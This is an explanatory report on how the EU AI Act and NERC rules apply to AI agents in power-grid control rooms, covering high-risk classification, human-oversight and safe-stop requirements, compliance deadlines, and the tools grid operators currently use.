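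The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* includes no electricity example of an agent that operates switches on the grid, and its closest comparison is from road traffic. It classes a system that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights as high-risk, but not one that analyses traffic flow without triggering any changes. By that logic, an autonomous grid agent would be high-risk and an agent that only makes suggestions might not be.

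In the electricity examples, a program that predicts outages and alerts the control centre is likewise not high-risk, because the operator decides what to do and a false warning doesn't itself cause an outage. This reasoning seems to cover the alarms in L2RPN, but it doesn't account for the possibility that operators come to depend on the alarms and stop looking for trouble themselves, which could make a missed warning dangerous.

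Two of the examples would be difficult for a TSO to tell apart. A program that detects anomalies in grid data is high-risk if it supports decisions about grid stability, but not if it detects the anomalies so that an operator can check them. The Commission planned to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026).

### What the Act requires, and from when

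The AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. They must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, which may involve backups or fail-safe plans, and must resist attempts to manipulate their data or inputs. The Act does not specify a maximum blackout rate or a required number of test weeks. Technical standards were supposed to provide such details, but they are late.

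The Act's rules on human oversight are more specific. The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, interpret its output, override it, and stop it safely. Stopping safely is the difficult part for a grid agent. If an operator stops an agent after ten actions of a 20-action sequence like Baidu's, the grid may be in a layout that nobody chose or checked. A safe stop would require either that every intermediate layout be acceptable or that there be a tested way back.

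Suppliers of high-risk systems for electricity assess their own compliance. Of the Act's use cases, only biometric ones, such as facial recognition, can require an outside assessment body. A TSO therefore can't assume that an independent expert has tested an agent just because its supplier has completed the legal procedure. It would have to ask for the evidence or do the testing itself.

These obligations were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The 2026 amendment, in force since 27 July, moved the date for systems in critical infrastructure to 2 December 2027. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the delay to a lack of technical standards and approved assessment bodies. For AI in products that fall under separate safety laws, the date is now 2 August 2028.

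Systems already in service before December 2027 are exempt until their design changes significantly, though public authorities must bring theirs into compliance by 2 August 2030. GridOptions would therefore be exempt even if it counted as high-risk. A learned agent could lose the exemption when it is retrained, if retraining counts as a significant design change. The amendment's explanation of the exemption doesn't mention retraining. Retraining can change nearly every decision an agent makes without changing its code, so for safety purposes a TSO should test a retrained agent as if it were new.

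In North America, mandatory standards set by the reliability body NERC require TSOs to staff their real-time control positions with certified operators and to assess the state of the grid at least every 30 minutes. An agent could help with the assessment, but it couldn't replace the certified operator.

### What TSOs use in 2026

The tools TSOs use mostly calculate, search or organise information. The table lists tools whose use or planned testing at a TSO has been described publicly.

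| System | TSO and status | Uses RL? |
|---|---|---|
| GridOptions | TenneT; proposes switching plans in the Dutch control room | No, it uses optimisation |
| ReFlow | TenneT; in production for security analysis | No, it runs power flow simulations in parallel |
| OperatorFabric | RTE; in eight control centres | No, it coordinates messages and tasks |
| AINETUS | RTE; integration planned for April 2026 | Yes |

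ReFlow took five months from the start of the project to its first use in production. TenneT could move that quickly partly because ReFlow performs an established calculation faster, using a simulation engine that RTE and others already had in production. TenneT can compare its results with those of the older tools, case by case. An RL agent that proposes a new sequence of switching actions has no reference answer to compare against, which is one reason it needs longer testing.

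Elia Group's topology optimiser also relies on search instead of RL. Other organisations are introducing AI for analysis and forecasting. VDE (2026) reports that the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB-AST presented GridCompanion in April, which helps control-room staff with their analyses but doesn't intervene in the grid. ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, lists uses of machine learning in grid operation and planning, including forecasts and decision support, in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025). PJM (2024), which runs a grid in the eastern United States, concluded from its own experiments that AI has enormous potential but that realising it will take time.

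TSOs may first use language models in planning studies, where nobody has to act within minutes. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (2026) proposes agents that turn a request into a series of steps and call simulation programs to carry them out. The design includes a record of every step, access limits that depend on the user's role, and expert validation in critical cases. An engineer can then repeat a doubtful calculation before anyone uses the result.

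Topology control by AI is at an earlier stage. *Knowledge Sharing Brief AI in Power Systems*, from AEMO, the Australian market and system operator, lists topology optimisation among potential research areas and notes that a lack of computing power limits many approaches. No TSO appears to have published results from running an RL agent in shadow mode, which would be the easiest way to find out how such an agent performs on live data.
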